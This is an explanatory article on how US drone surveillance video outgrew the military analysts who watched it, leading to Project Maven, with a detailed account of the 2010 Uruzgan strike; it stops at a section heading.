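# Drone video overload and the origins of Project Maven

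## How does drone video become intelligence?

In the 2000s and 2010s the United States flew surveillance drones over Afghanistan, Iraq and other war zones, and they came to record more video than military analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven, a programme to sort the footage with machine learning. Whether it helped is still an open question. The public record only partly shows what analysts did once software began to select what they looked at, and whether the air strikes that drew on their work became more accurate, because the military keeps much of Maven's use secret.

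Video becomes intelligence when someone watches it, judges what it shows and tells a person who can act on it. The military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, explained the terms in a study for the Air Force, *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012). Processing converts what a sensor has collected into a usable form, exploitation analyses it, and dissemination gets the results to the people who need them. This work is best documented for the period around 2010, when the Air Force's main video drones were the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper.

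### From the aircraft to Nevada

Each flight needed two crews. Predators and Reapers could not yet take off or land by themselves, so a launch and recovery team at an airfield near the war controlled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. Once the drone was in the air, the team handed it to a mission crew in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base, 35 miles outside Las Vegas.

*Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, traces the signal from a Predator drone flown from Kandahar in February 2010. The mission ended in a mistaken air strike in Uruzgan province that killed up to 23 Afghans, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010). The signal travelled over a satellite link to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then through a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic and across North America to a ground control station at Creech.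 There, a sensor operator sat to the pilot's right and steered the camera. The crew also included a mission intelligence coordinator, who handled incoming intelligence, and, on that flight, a safety observer.

The sensor operator pointed the camera where the "customer", usually the commander of a unit on the ground, wanted it. That unit could often watch too, because ground forces carried terminals that received the raw video. So at least three groups might see the same video within seconds: the drone crew, the troops, and a team of analysts elsewhere, who were the only ones whose sole job was to watch it.

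### What the camera shows and what it hides

Full-motion video (FMV) is video at television-like frame rates. RAND defines it as at least 24 frames a second, roughly the point at which movement looks fluid. The standard camera on the Predator and Reaper produced 30 frames a second, in colour by day and in infrared by day or night.

To get that quality, the camera had to view a very small area. RAND puts the ground covered at tens or hundreds of square metres, which at the upper end is a tennis court or two. Airmen call this the soda-straw view. The operator could zoom out, but people and vehicles then appeared smaller and less detailed. If two cars parted at a junction, the camera could follow only one of them closely. It also couldn't show what had happened at a place before the aircraft arrived, or that a person was about to walk into the frame.

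Adding analysts does not solve the problem of a drone camera's narrow view. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, describes a commander who doubled every position on his analysis crew when the number of vehicles to track went up. Gregory thinks this was sensible, but the extra people were all looking at the same narrow view.

Engineers tried to widen the drone's view with wide-area motion imagery (WAMI), in which an array of cameras covers square kilometres at once at a lower frame rate. The Air Force's first such sensor, Gorgon Stare, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. Its successor, ARGUS, was built around a 1.8-gigapixel camera and was meant to cover more than 100 square kilometres. But the full image was too big for one screen and contained too much data for the links of the time to carry. The plan in 2012 was therefore to send analysts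 in the United States only cut-outs, ten or more from each Gorgon Stare, each about as large as an ordinary drone's view. Analysts would still receive many narrow views, and each might need someone's full attention.

### The analysts and the chat room

The Air Force sent most of its drone video for analysis to the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), a network of ground sites. The network grew out of a 1992 system that fit into 27 transportable shelters, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025). Sources differ on its size. An earlier U.S. Air Force fact sheet with the same title (2011) lists 45 sites, while *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a staff-college paper by an Air Force major, gives 27 locations and 5,400 people. Because the sites shared one network, they could swap feeds when weather or a technical fault disrupted the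 day's plan.

A standard video crew at one of these sites had at least three members. One analyst kept "eyes on" the video continuously and said aloud what was happening. Another typed and communicated with the drone crew and the troops. A supervisor ran the shift. The official crew size was seven, but the larger sites usually managed with three or four. Watching and typing were separate jobs because nobody can watch a video continuously while reading a scrolling chat window.

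RAND concluded that the Air Force was right to keep one analyst on every feed that needed live watching, although a guard in a shopping-centre control room may have a dozen screens. It drew on British research from the early 1970s, when the Home Office had put cameras into prisons after a series of escapes. Tickner and colleagues showed people staged footage of prisoners at routine work, with suspicious incidents mixed in, and asked them to press a button when they saw one. Observers caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine, and no more than 64 percent with sixteen. In one test, the detection rate also fell from 71 percent to 62 percent in the second hour. These percentages should not be applied to drone video, because a fixed view of a prison yard is very different from a view of an Afghan road from a moving aircraft, but adding screens would probably make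 drone analysts miss more too.

Special operations units called the analyst who reported to the drone crew a screener. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) describes one who worked on the Uruzgan mission, a civilian contractor at Hurlburt Field in Florida. As "primary screener", she oversaw six video analysts. Minute by minute, she condensed their observations and her own into written reports and sent them by chat to the pilot at Creech, who passed the information to the Army unit in Afghanistan. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book of that name, describes a slightly different team, with a tactical coordinator over two screeners, two video analysts (one watching, one typing) and a geospatial analyst. In that account, the messages went first to the intelligence coordinator in Nevada.

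By either account, the screeners' input reached the ground as words, after three to five people had heard, typed, shortened or repeated them. The screener in Florida had no direct line to the Army captain making the decision.

Air Force officers described a much flatter system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beyond Reachback* (2009), Colonel Kevin Wooton, who commanded the analysts at Beale Air Force Base in California, said that chat had nearly put an end to "playing telephone". Everyone in a Predator mission's chat room saw each message at the same time, including the analysts, the regional air operations centre, several intelligence organisations and the joint terminal attack controller, the person with the troops who directs aircraft on to targets.

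Both descriptions can be true, since access varied by chat room and special operations forces protected theirs separately. But the flat network carried only what people typed. RAND found analysts following a dozen chat rooms at once, while the drone crew and the ground unit talked by radio. As of 2012, the Air Force was only beginning to let analysts listen to those radio conversations, and drone crews did not always copy them into chat.

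The work alternated between boredom and emergencies. Hollock describes "pattern of life" missions, in which the drone circles one place so that analysts can learn its daily routine, and a whole shift may pass with nothing to report. The same analyst might then have to follow a fast pursuit or help troops under fire. Since the drones carried missiles, analysts also had to warn the pilot of any risk to civilians before he fired. They gave assessments, but the military chain of command had authority over the strike. By Hollock's count, an analyst needed about 44 weeks of training, most of it on still images. The video training took four to six of those weeks, nearly all of it on live missions under an instructor.

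The finished report came last and was the least important product. RAND regards a video crew's live exchange with the troops as its main product and the written report as largely a record of that exchange, often with chat text pasted in. Its researchers watched one analyst hand a report editor a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use for an incident from an hour earlier.

The Air Force has since stopped assigning one crew to each aircraft. The change began in 2019 and finished in 2025, according to Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*. Teams now take on an intelligence problem and use any relevant sources. An officer told Carriere that under the old model, an analyst might have the answer in an open source, but "your job was to report on the MQ-9 data".

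### How many people one patrol takes

The Air Force counted its drone capacity in combat air patrols, or CAPs. One CAP is the ability to keep a drone watching around the clock. It is usually allotted four aircraft, because each has to return to refuel. RAND lists the people behind a single Predator or Reaper CAP as follows.

| Group | Airmen | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 49 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 5 mission coordinators, 8 maintenance, 2 leadership, 14 administrative |
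| Launch and recovery | 59 | 3 pilots, 3 sensor operators, 53 maintenance |
| PED | 84 | 30 FMV analysts, 23 signals intelligence analysts, 14 maintenance, 17 support |
| Total | 192 | |

The total is a maximum and includes enough people to cover several shifts a day, leave and illness, so far fewer than 192 people were at work at any one time. The thirty video analysts, for instance, filled the seven seats of the official crew, a little over four people per seat. Patrols that shared a base also shared staff, and a second CAP from the same airfield might need half the launch maintenance crew or less. The Los Angeles Times cites a lower Air Force figure of about 168 people to keep one Predator up for 24 hours. It gives no breakdown, so the difference may only reflect who is counted as crew.

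Fewer than one in six of the 192 people were video analysts, so a machine that did all their watching would leave most of the cost of a patrol unchanged. The analysts were the pressing problem because of how their numbers grew. The number of pilots and mechanics depends on the number of aircraft, but under the staffing rules of the time the number of video analysts depended on the number of pictures, and wide-area cameras were about to multiply the pictures from each aircraft.

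### Three uses of the same video

The consequences of an analyst missing something depend on what the video is for. RAND sorts PED by how soon the results are needed, which divides work on drone video into three rather different jobs.

Analysts who watch live video in support of troops work on a timescale of seconds or minutes. They are part of the operation, and their mistakes can reach the commander before anyone has had time to check them. Air National Guard analysts in Kansas used a TiVo, a home video recorder, to show the feed on a large wall 20 to 30 seconds late, so that a colleague could check a call against the replay. RAND thought that software might soon take over some of the watching, but in less urgent situations.

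Analysts who take a second look at video after a mission have hours or days to do it, so they can stop, rewind and ask someone else. In 2012 this was still unusual for drone footage, because the Air Force was managing to watch everything as it came in. RAND expected that to change, with supervisors practising "PED triage", deciding what someone must watch live and what can wait. Less critical footage would be recorded and reviewed later, mostly in fast-forward. A less obvious danger is that footage set aside may never be watched, and nobody will know what was in it.

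Searching the archive for patterns takes weeks or months. Analysts combine old video with other intelligence to find connections that no single mission revealed. They can also learn from what did not happen, which incident reports seldom record. In 2012 the Air Force was poorly set up for this work. Agencies outside the DCGS could generally get the reports but not the video, and one airman told RAND that the archive software had been adopted only because it made PowerPoint slides easier to build. Because so little of the archive was being searched, even mediocre software could help. Software that found half the trucks in a month of old footage would give analysts leads they would otherwise never have had, but missing the other half on a live feed could leave troops without warning of an ambush.

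## How far did the footage outgrow the people who watched it?

The American fleet of video drones grew fast in the 2000s, and the Air Force roughly kept pace by adding crews. The best-known figures about drone video overload, such as the claim that the Air Force would need more than 100,000 analysts, were projections based on the footage officials expected from new wide-area cameras. The footage that had piled up by 2010 was mostly old video that an analyst had watched live and nobody had gone back to.

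### From a handful of aircraft to nearly sixty patrols

When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the Air Force had only a handful of aircraft there that could provide video. By about 2010, according to RAND, it had hundreds. *Standards for Motion* (Buxbaum, 2011) gives much larger counts, from a few dozen sensors and aircraft to thousands in ten years, probably because it includes the small drones that individual units launch for themselves.

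Air Force planners preferred to count combat air patrols (CAPs). The trade publication Defense Industry Daily put the number over the two countries at 39 in about 2009, and by early 2011 the Air Force had somewhat fewer than 60. It had planned to level off at 50 in fiscal 2013, but the Quadrennial Defense Review, the strategy statement the Pentagon issues every four years, then raised the goal to 65.

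Hours of video are harder to establish. RAND's figure of more than 10,000 hours a month from Afghanistan and Iraq comes from a New York Times article of March 2009, so it was three years old when RAND published it. Defense Industry Daily reports that American drones produced 24 years' worth of video in 2009, or about 17,500 hours a month. In October 2012, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unblinking Eye* put the Air force's surveillance flying at more than 1,500 hours a day, about two-thirds of it by aircraft that collect video. If their cameras ran for the whole of each flight, they would have collected about 30,000 hours of video a month.

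These figures are easier to compare when each is converted to the number of cameras that would have to run day and night to produce it. One such camera records one year of video per year.

| Period | Published figure | Cameras running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 | Over 10,000 hours a month, Afghanistan and Iraq (RAND) | about 14 |
| 2009 | 24 years' worth in the year, American drones (Defense Industry Daily) | 24 |
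| 2012 | About 1,000 hours a day, Air Force (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | about 42 |

The three figures cover different fleets, so they show the growth only roughly, but all of them are small. Watching 42 cameras takes 42 people at any moment, plus the colleagues who type and supervise, and the Air Force had far more people than that. Its drone task force estimated that about 4,750 people worked on PED for its drones in fiscal 2011. At the official maximum of 84 PED staff per patrol, they could cover 56 patrols, about as many as the Air Force was flying.

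The numbers may match so closely because the task force got its estimate by multiplying patrols by the official crew size. If so, 4,750 is a count of positions, some of which may have been unfilled. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2010 that the military had rapidly expanded its collection in Iraq and Afghanistan since 2002, while its capacity for PED remained limited.

### One aircraft, sixty-five pictures

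Until 2011, staffing needs were simple to calculate because each patrol had one camera and produced one picture. RAND calls such a picture a "motion imagery spot", a continuous patch of ground the size of a single soda-straw view. With wide-area cameras, one patrol could produce many pictures. Each Gorgon Stare would supply ten or more cut-outs, and ARGUS could supply 65. In an Air Force forecast that RAND reproduced, the total rose from fewer than 60 "spot equivalents" to nearly 4,000 by 2015.

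RAND's calculation uses 3,900, which is 60 times 65, so the forecast seems to assume that about sixty patrols would all carry ARGUS within four years. Even if the planners had another mix in mind, they must have counted on many ARGUS cameras, since Gorgon Stare on all 65 patrols would have produced only about 650 views.

At the official rate of 30 video analysts per view, the totals come out as follows.

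| Case | Views | Video analysts at 30 per view |
|---|---|---|
| 65 patrols with ordinary cameras | 65 | 1,950 |
| One patrol with ARGUS | 65 | 1,950 |
| 65 patrols with Gorgon Stare | 650 | 19,500 |
| Forecast for 2015 | 3,900 | 117,000 |

On paper, then, a single ARGUS patrol would need as many video analysts as the whole planned fleet with ordinary cameras. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may have had a similar calculation in mind in November 2010. He said he needed 19 analysts for the feeds from one Predator and would need 2,000 for a Predator with next-generation sensors, according to The Washington Times (2010).

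The famous estimate comes from the last row of the table. It equals a third of the active-duty Air Force, and becomes 120,000 if the forecast is rounded up to 4,000 views. Comparing it with the 4,750 people already at work understates the increase, because that figure also includes signals analysts, maintenance and support staff. If video analysts made up the usual 30 in every 84, there were about 1,700 of them, and the forecast would have required nearly seventy times as many.

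RAND called 117,000 a fictitious "scare number" and pointed out that the smaller crews sites actually used would cut it roughly in half. Each supervisor could also handle more missions, as at an Indiana site where one commander oversaw four video missions. But half of 117,000 was still far too many people, and both adjustments keep the weakest assumption, that every cut-out from a wide-area image needs its own crew. RAND asked whether this was true but couldn't say, because the Air Force had not decided how to staff the new cameras. Each cut-out may not need its own crew, because ten cut-outs from one Gorgon Stare show places within a few kilometres of each other, and at any given moment several may show nothing of interest. A crew that knew the district could probably follow more than one, though the prison experiments suggest that it would miss more.

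RAND's estimate was soon repeated without its caveats. In March 2012 Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that a RAND study had found the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*. RAND's figure was for 2015, covered only video, and was meant as an example of naive multiplication. But James also thought the figure was absurd ("Obviously, we can't do that") and used it to argue for software.

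The most quoted phrase on the subject goes back to the same forecast. James's predecessor, Lieutenant General David Deptula, had presented the projections that RAND used, and in 2010 he warned that the Air Force would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) repeated the warning above two charts of his figures. Others used his prediction to describe the present, among them the retired Army general John Custer, who told AFCEA, an association of military communications and intelligence specialists, "We are swimming in sensors and drowning in data." The chart, RAND's 117,000 and James's 100,000 all rest on one guess about how many wide-area cameras the Air Force would fly, and the warning came from the man who presented that guess, so the four are not independent pieces of evidence.

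### What had piled up

Analysts seem to have watched nearly all the live video from the Air Force's Predators and Reapers around 2010, at least officially, so the word "backlog" is probably misleading if it suggests a queue of video that nobody has seen. *The UAV Data Firehose*, a post on Military.com, quotes a New York Times report from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where young analysts watched every second of the footage as it came in. That fits RAND's account.

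Air Force officials themselves made a slightly weaker claim to the Times, that they had kept up with the most urgent assignments. Analysts could also miss things in the video they watched, especially when many crews were at about half their official size. Cartwright called the feeds "Death TV" and thought it a waste of manpower to have someone stare at them for hours in the hope of seeing one thing move. And the claim covers only video that reached the Air Force's analysts, not footage from the small drones that ground units flew, whose operators might have been the only people watching.

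The archive was in much worse shape. According to the same Times report, analysts had retrieved only a small fraction of the stored video to look for patterns of insurgent activity over time. Nobody seems to have given a percentage, but the 24 years of video from 2009 come to about 210,000 hours. If each analyst spent 2,000 hours a year at a screen, 105 analysts could watch it all again in one year. It might be wiser to double that number, since people miss more after the first hour. Even 210 people is a small number next to 4,750, which suggests that a lack of staff was only part of the reason so little of the archive was searched.

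A better explanation is that most of the footage wasn't worth a second look and analysts had no quick way to find the part that was. The journalist Noah Shachtman told The Washington Times that 90 percent of such footage would be useless, but "you don't know which 10 percent will be important". His percentages are figurative, though the problem he described was real. As Buxbaum explains, the military's standard labels for video recorded the time and place, the aircraft, the sensor and the level of secrecy, but included no standard tag for what the video showed. An analyst could ask for footage of a certain road on a certain morning, but to find every large truck that had used the road that month, someone had to watch all of that month's footage of it.

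Some labels were also wrong or missing, most often on video from the small tactical drones. A software executive told Buxbaum that bad labels could mislead an inexperienced analyst about where the camera was pointing. People could still play such video, but they had trouble sending it to a central store and using it there. So some of the military's video never became searchable, even by time and place.

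The largest unseen share must have been in wide-area imagery, and RAND's numbers allow an estimate of it. Even if each of Gorgon Stare's ten cut-outs took in 1,000 square metres, which is generous for a soda-straw view, together they would cover a hundredth of a square kilometre, well under 1 percent of the several square kilometres that the camera recorded. ARGUS's 65 cut-outs, at the same size, would cover less than a tenth of 1 percent of its more than 100 square kilometres. The rest was recorded, but the analysts in the United States would not see it live. The Air Force planned to put teams near the war to work on the imagery, so the share that no one examined may have been somewhat smaller.

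According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, James said that Gorgon Stare and Blue Devil, another surveillance programme that the Air Force had rushed into use, generated 53 terabytes a day, equivalent to 12 years of video. If so, the two programmes produced in one day the equivalent of half of what all American drones had filmed in 2009. This compares amounts of data and is a poor guide to the workload, because most of the footage showed fields and rooftops at two frames a second, and no one would have watched it from end to end.

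In the same speech James said that the Air Force's high-definition video systems produced 80 years of video a day. Filming that much would take 29,200 cameras running non-stop, but the aircraft that collected video flew about 1,000 hours a day in total, so the figure can't be a measure of filming time. Eighty years of video in a year would need only 80 cameras, which is much closer to the size of the fleet, so James or the reporter may have mistaken a yearly figure for a daily one.

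Sometimes the problem was getting data to the analysts at all. A 2014 RAND study for the Navy found that as little as 5 percent of what surveillance platforms collected reached the Navy analysts who needed to see it. For analysts on ships, extremely slow downloads were much of the reason. The figure covers many kinds of Navy sensor data, so it does not mean that analysts watched only 5 percent of drone video. Navy analysts had a rule of thumb that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for the right data and 20 percent looking at it. Putting more people on the ships would have done little to speed up the downloads or shorten the search.

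### What became of the forecast

The 4,000 views almost certainly did not arrive on time. In its fiscal 2014 budget papers, the U.S. Air Force scheduled about $27 million for a new line of WAMI development in fiscal 2015. In the next year's papers, it postponed the start to fiscal 2017 and planned no more development money for Gorgon Stare after fiscal 2014. Development budgets don't show how many finished cameras were in the air, and those already built could keep flying. But the Air Force is unlikely to have left its wide-area development line empty in fiscal 2015 and 2016 if it was about to put ARGUS on every patrol by 2015. James had said the Air Force needed more time to tell whether the rushed programmes were worth the expense.

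The Air Force was also buying fewer drones. By late 2012 it had cut its yearly purchase of Reapers from 48 to 24, and Predator production had ended the year before. The number of analysts needed depended less on whether the Air Force reached its goal of 65 patrols than on what those patrols carried, since 65 ordinary cameras need only 1,950 video analysts. The analyst force never grew to 117,000. In 2017 Hollock counted 5,400 people in the entire Distributed Common Ground System.

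Even so, analysts were under strain. In 2016 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a senior Pentagon intelligence official who would run Project Maven a year later, told a conference that the military was collecting so much data of all kinds that PED had become a limiting factor. "It'll only get worse," he said. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who by then had James's job, described his airmen as extremely stressed and said that the nation was asking more of the Air Force than it had people to do. Trajectory's *Joint PED Panel Discusses Challenges* (2016) reports both remarks. The complaints came from officials who were asking industry for help, and neither man gave a figure for unwatched video. But they plausibly describe a force that could cover its feeds only by overworking its people and had few to spare for the archive.

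Recent official statements have focused more on staffing than on hours of video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite and aerial imagery and now runs much of Maven. In July 2024 its director, Frank Whitworth, told Defense One (2024) that he did not expect "the number of eyes, the number of brains" to increase. He was counting on AI to make up the difference. The agency had also announced that it could spend almost $500 million on finished analysis from satellite companies, which moves some of the work outside the government.

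### Why commanders kept asking for more

According to Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010), Brigadier General Thomas Cole, the head of the Army's sensor programmes, told an industry audience in February 2010, "We don't need any more sensors!" Nine months later Cartwright said he was getting "love notes" from General David Petraeus, the commander in Afghanistan, about an 800 percent shortfall in surveillance. It isn't clear what the 800 percent refers to, but Petraeus evidently wanted several times more surveillance than he had.

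Both generals could be right, because they were short of different things. A commander wanted a camera over his troops now, and the picture was useful to him as soon as the drone arrived, often before any analyst had reported on it. Each extra patrol covered another unit, but it also added work for analysts thousands of miles away, who answered to someone else. If no one searched the archived recording, the commander lost something too, perhaps a warning about a bomb-maker's habits, but he had no way of knowing.

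GAO's *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2011) found that commanders asked for more surveillance because the systems had worked well, and that the Pentagon had increased its investment significantly since 2001. Demand did not fall when the war in Iraq ended. In March 2012 General Douglas Fraser, whose command covered Latin America, said, "I could always use more ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), and added that he was no different from anyone else.

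The Pentagon could also send a camera to the battlefield much faster than it could improve the system that handled its footage. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had set up a task force to speed sensors to Afghanistan, and its director wanted new products on the battlefield within a year of signing a contract. Otto said that a major software update for the Distributed Common Ground System had been taking up to seven years. The task force's director told the same 2010 conference as Cartwright that analysts no longer had time to sift through the data and needed computer filters, even as he was sending wide-area cameras to Afghanistan as fast as he could. Custer thought the Pentagon kept avoiding the problem of analysis so that it could go on building sensors.

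The military's way of counting made the sidestepping easier. Planners measured both demand and resources in patrols, which are easy to count. Analysts' contribution is harder to measure, as RAND noted, so a request for "five more CAPs" had a clear meaning while a request for better use of the existing ones did not. RAND suggested that the Air Force first define demand by the intelligence commanders needed, then work out how many views analysts had to watch. A commander who wants to know whether a road is safe on market days may need another drone, or someone to search last month's video of the road.

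## Did too much video cause mistakes in the field?

Too much video was probably not the main cause of the two best-documented mistakes of the period. American helicopters killed up to 23 civilians in Uruzgan province in February 2010, and a Predator killed two American servicemen near Sangin in April 2011. Each time, an analyst watching the live feed had noticed something that should at least have delayed the attack, but someone more directly involved in the attack doubted the observation. However, analysts also made their own mistakes in Uruzgan, and experiments give good reason to think that people who watch screens for hours miss things.

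### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

The Uruzgan strike is unusually well documented. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated it for the American command in Afghanistan, compiled a file of about 2,000 pages, with 57 interviews and a 76-page transcript of what the drone crew said to each other and over the radio. The file was released in 28 parts in May 2011, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database*, a collection of government documents. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls it the only public record of a drone crew at work during a live operation. Derek Gregory used it for his reconstruction of the strike.

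According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), three Chinook helicopters took off from a remote American outpost in north-western Uruzgan at 2:45 a.m. on 21 February. They carried a Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory in the village of Khod. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village.

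The Army captain in charge on the ground needed "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that he had a legitimate military target, before he could order a strike. The gunship's crew couldn't give him that, and at 5:34 they left because they were short of fuel. From then on a single Predator followed the vehicles. The screeners in Florida sent chat messages to its crew in Nevada, and the pilot chose what to relay by radio to the air controller with the captain.

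Gregory's third instalment in Geographical Imaginations follows the messages minute by minute. The most important ones, in Afghan time, were these.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible weapon, possibly a rifle |
| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child near an SUV, then two | Two "possible children" in the SUV |
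| 7:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing |
| After 7:30 | 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children; later, only one adolescent | The same, plus the crew's own guess of "early teens" |

The crew argued about the children before the pilot reported them. The sensor operator swore, asked where the child was, and said he didn't think people had children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't written "possible child" and why the screeners were so quick to identify children but not rifles, then added the word "possible" himself.

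He told McHale that this was what the crew did whenever they were unsure of a screener's call. The rule is defensible, and he had called the rifle "possible" too. But if the printout a sergeant read to McHale is accurate, the screeners had used that word only for the weapon. (The sergeant later insisted that everything had been "possible" before the strike.) So the captain heard about a rifle and two children as if they were equally doubtful, although the screeners had been surer of the children.

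At 5:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into the SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, and a minute later, without asking the screeners, the pilot radioed that the crew had witnessed the "potential use of human shields". Gregory can't tell whether the two reports describe the same event. The pilot's squadron commander later argued that talk of human shields would make everyone more careful about shooting. Such talk also implied that the other passengers were Taliban.

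The sensor operator interpreted other details as evidence of a threat too. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, he took this as a sign that they were Taliban. When the screeners reported an adolescent, he answered that teenagers can fight.

By then, the screeners themselves had begun to soften their wording. The primary screener told McHale that she had changed "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. When the word "adolescents" reached the air controller, he replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

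### Leaving or flanking?

Shortly before seven, two F-15 fighter jets flew over the area. The captain, who had asked for helicopters, was furious. The vehicles, which had been heading south towards Khod, turned west along a ridge. The air controller now suspected they were trying to outflank the troops.

The primary screener, who had been tracking the route on a digital map, saw that the vehicles had passed every road they could have used for a flanking move. She wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be evading the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The mission intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and that the jets had spooked them. The pilot had told the ground force that he couldn't yet say whether the vehicles were flanking or leaving. So the captain had heard that they might be leaving, but not that the analysts believed they were.

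The pilot told McHale that treating the movement as a possible attack was the "most conservative" call, because it kept the troops safe. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean holding fire. Both meanings are reasonable, but under the pilot's, every doubt about the vehicles was a reason to treat the people in them as a threat.

At the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and mostly watched. All three senior officers there were asleep. Shortly after eight, the day shift called in a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who looked at the video and the chat printouts. He found no hostile act or hostile intent. The vehicles were 12.8 km from the troops and moving away. He also reasoned that, because the picture was so poor, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be fairly young.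 He advised a show of force, and the headquarters agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, at Bagram, was watching the same feed and believed the vehicles were closing on Khod. He phoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He told the investigators that he "missed" the icon in the corner of the video that showed the direction of travel.

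Nobody told the captain about the lawyer's advice or the plan to stop the vehicles. To reach him, staff in Kandahar had to send a chat message to the drone crew in Nevada, the pilot had to relay it by radio, and the captain then had to switch on a satellite phone. He was also alarmed by intercepted talk of fighters joining up, reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, and gunfire to the south. He decided that the vehicles were about to complete an encirclement.

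The captain says he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was going to clear the helicopters to attack. The day officer there said they would have stopped him if they had known. McHale couldn't settle the matter because his team received a log of the captain's reports that ended at 6:50.

At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. One of McHale's investigators put the vehicles 15 km from Khod at the time, and Holder puts them 21 km away. The gunship's crew had first seen them about 5.5 km from Khod, so by either estimate they had travelled a long way in the wrong direction for an attack.

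The Kiowa crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The first report of women came within six minutes of the strike, and the first report of children within 25. The passengers had no weapons. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark because they feared attack by the Taliban. Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators identified 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's official release, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

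### Overload or misjudgment?

Almost a year later, Air Force and Army officials told The New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause of the strike. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a crew who had to monitor the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. The crew had solid reports of children but did not focus on them enough, much as an office worker loses track of an important email. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

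The transcript doesn't fit this explanation well. The crew kept track of the messages about children. They read them aloud, disputed them and passed on a weaker version within about two minutes. They also had enough time. They followed three vehicles for more than three hours, and the vehicles rarely went faster than 10 miles an hour and stood still for about half an hour for repairs.

Overload should also make a crew miss all kinds of messages, about weapons as well as children. This crew relayed a possible weapon sighting immediately, argued over the reports of children, and never relayed the screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving. Overloaded people may fall back on what they already expect, which would produce the same pattern. Shanker and Richtel mention research suggesting that heavy multitasking makes it harder to tell good information from bad. But the crew's expectations were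 just as strong when little was happening. While the vehicles were being repaired, the crew suggested that the passengers had left their rifles inside and might be sitting on the parts of a mortar.

I find the lawyer's quick conclusion hard to square with overload too.

Cowan had the same video and messages as everyone else, and within about half an hour he concluded that the vehicles were not a legitimate target. His one advantage over the crew was that he arrived late and had not spent the night expecting an attack.

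McHale blamed how people interpreted and reported what they saw. He found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" any sign that the vehicles were not an attacking force, and he called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts, which gave the captain no useful analysis and then took 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties. The captain had waited for hours before attacking, but McHale thought the crew and the command posts had wasted that time. A US Air Force (2010) statement described the findings more mildly, as discrepancies in communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

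This explanation fits the record better, though it overstates the crew's fault on one point. The pilot told the ground force at least twice that there might be children. The captain and his air controller knew that young people might be in the vehicles and went ahead, partly because they had seen Afghan fighters of 12 or 13. Yet McHale found, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the crew had led the captain to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. McHale's findings also don't explain why the crew, which had hours to think, kept interpreting the evidence the same way.

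Holder argues that the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movements because the rules of engagement required signs of hostile intent before a strike. In his view, they had already settled on a strike and had an incentive to interpret the video in ways that would keep it lawful, though they were not lying. He points out that McHale found no breach of the rules and treated much of this behaviour as normal. Since the Uruzgan file is the only one of its kind, nobody outside the military can check how normal it was.

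The captain, who could not see the vehicles himself, may be the person most likely to have been overloaded, but very little of what he was dealing with was video. While he weighed the reports about the vehicles, he was also following radio intercepts and arranging aircraft, and his men were searching the village and had detained 70 people for questioning.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. Most of the changes he approved were to training, and they included standard terms for use under stress. McHale also wanted the military to drop the term "military-aged male", because people had come to hear it as "hostile".

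### The analyst in Indiana

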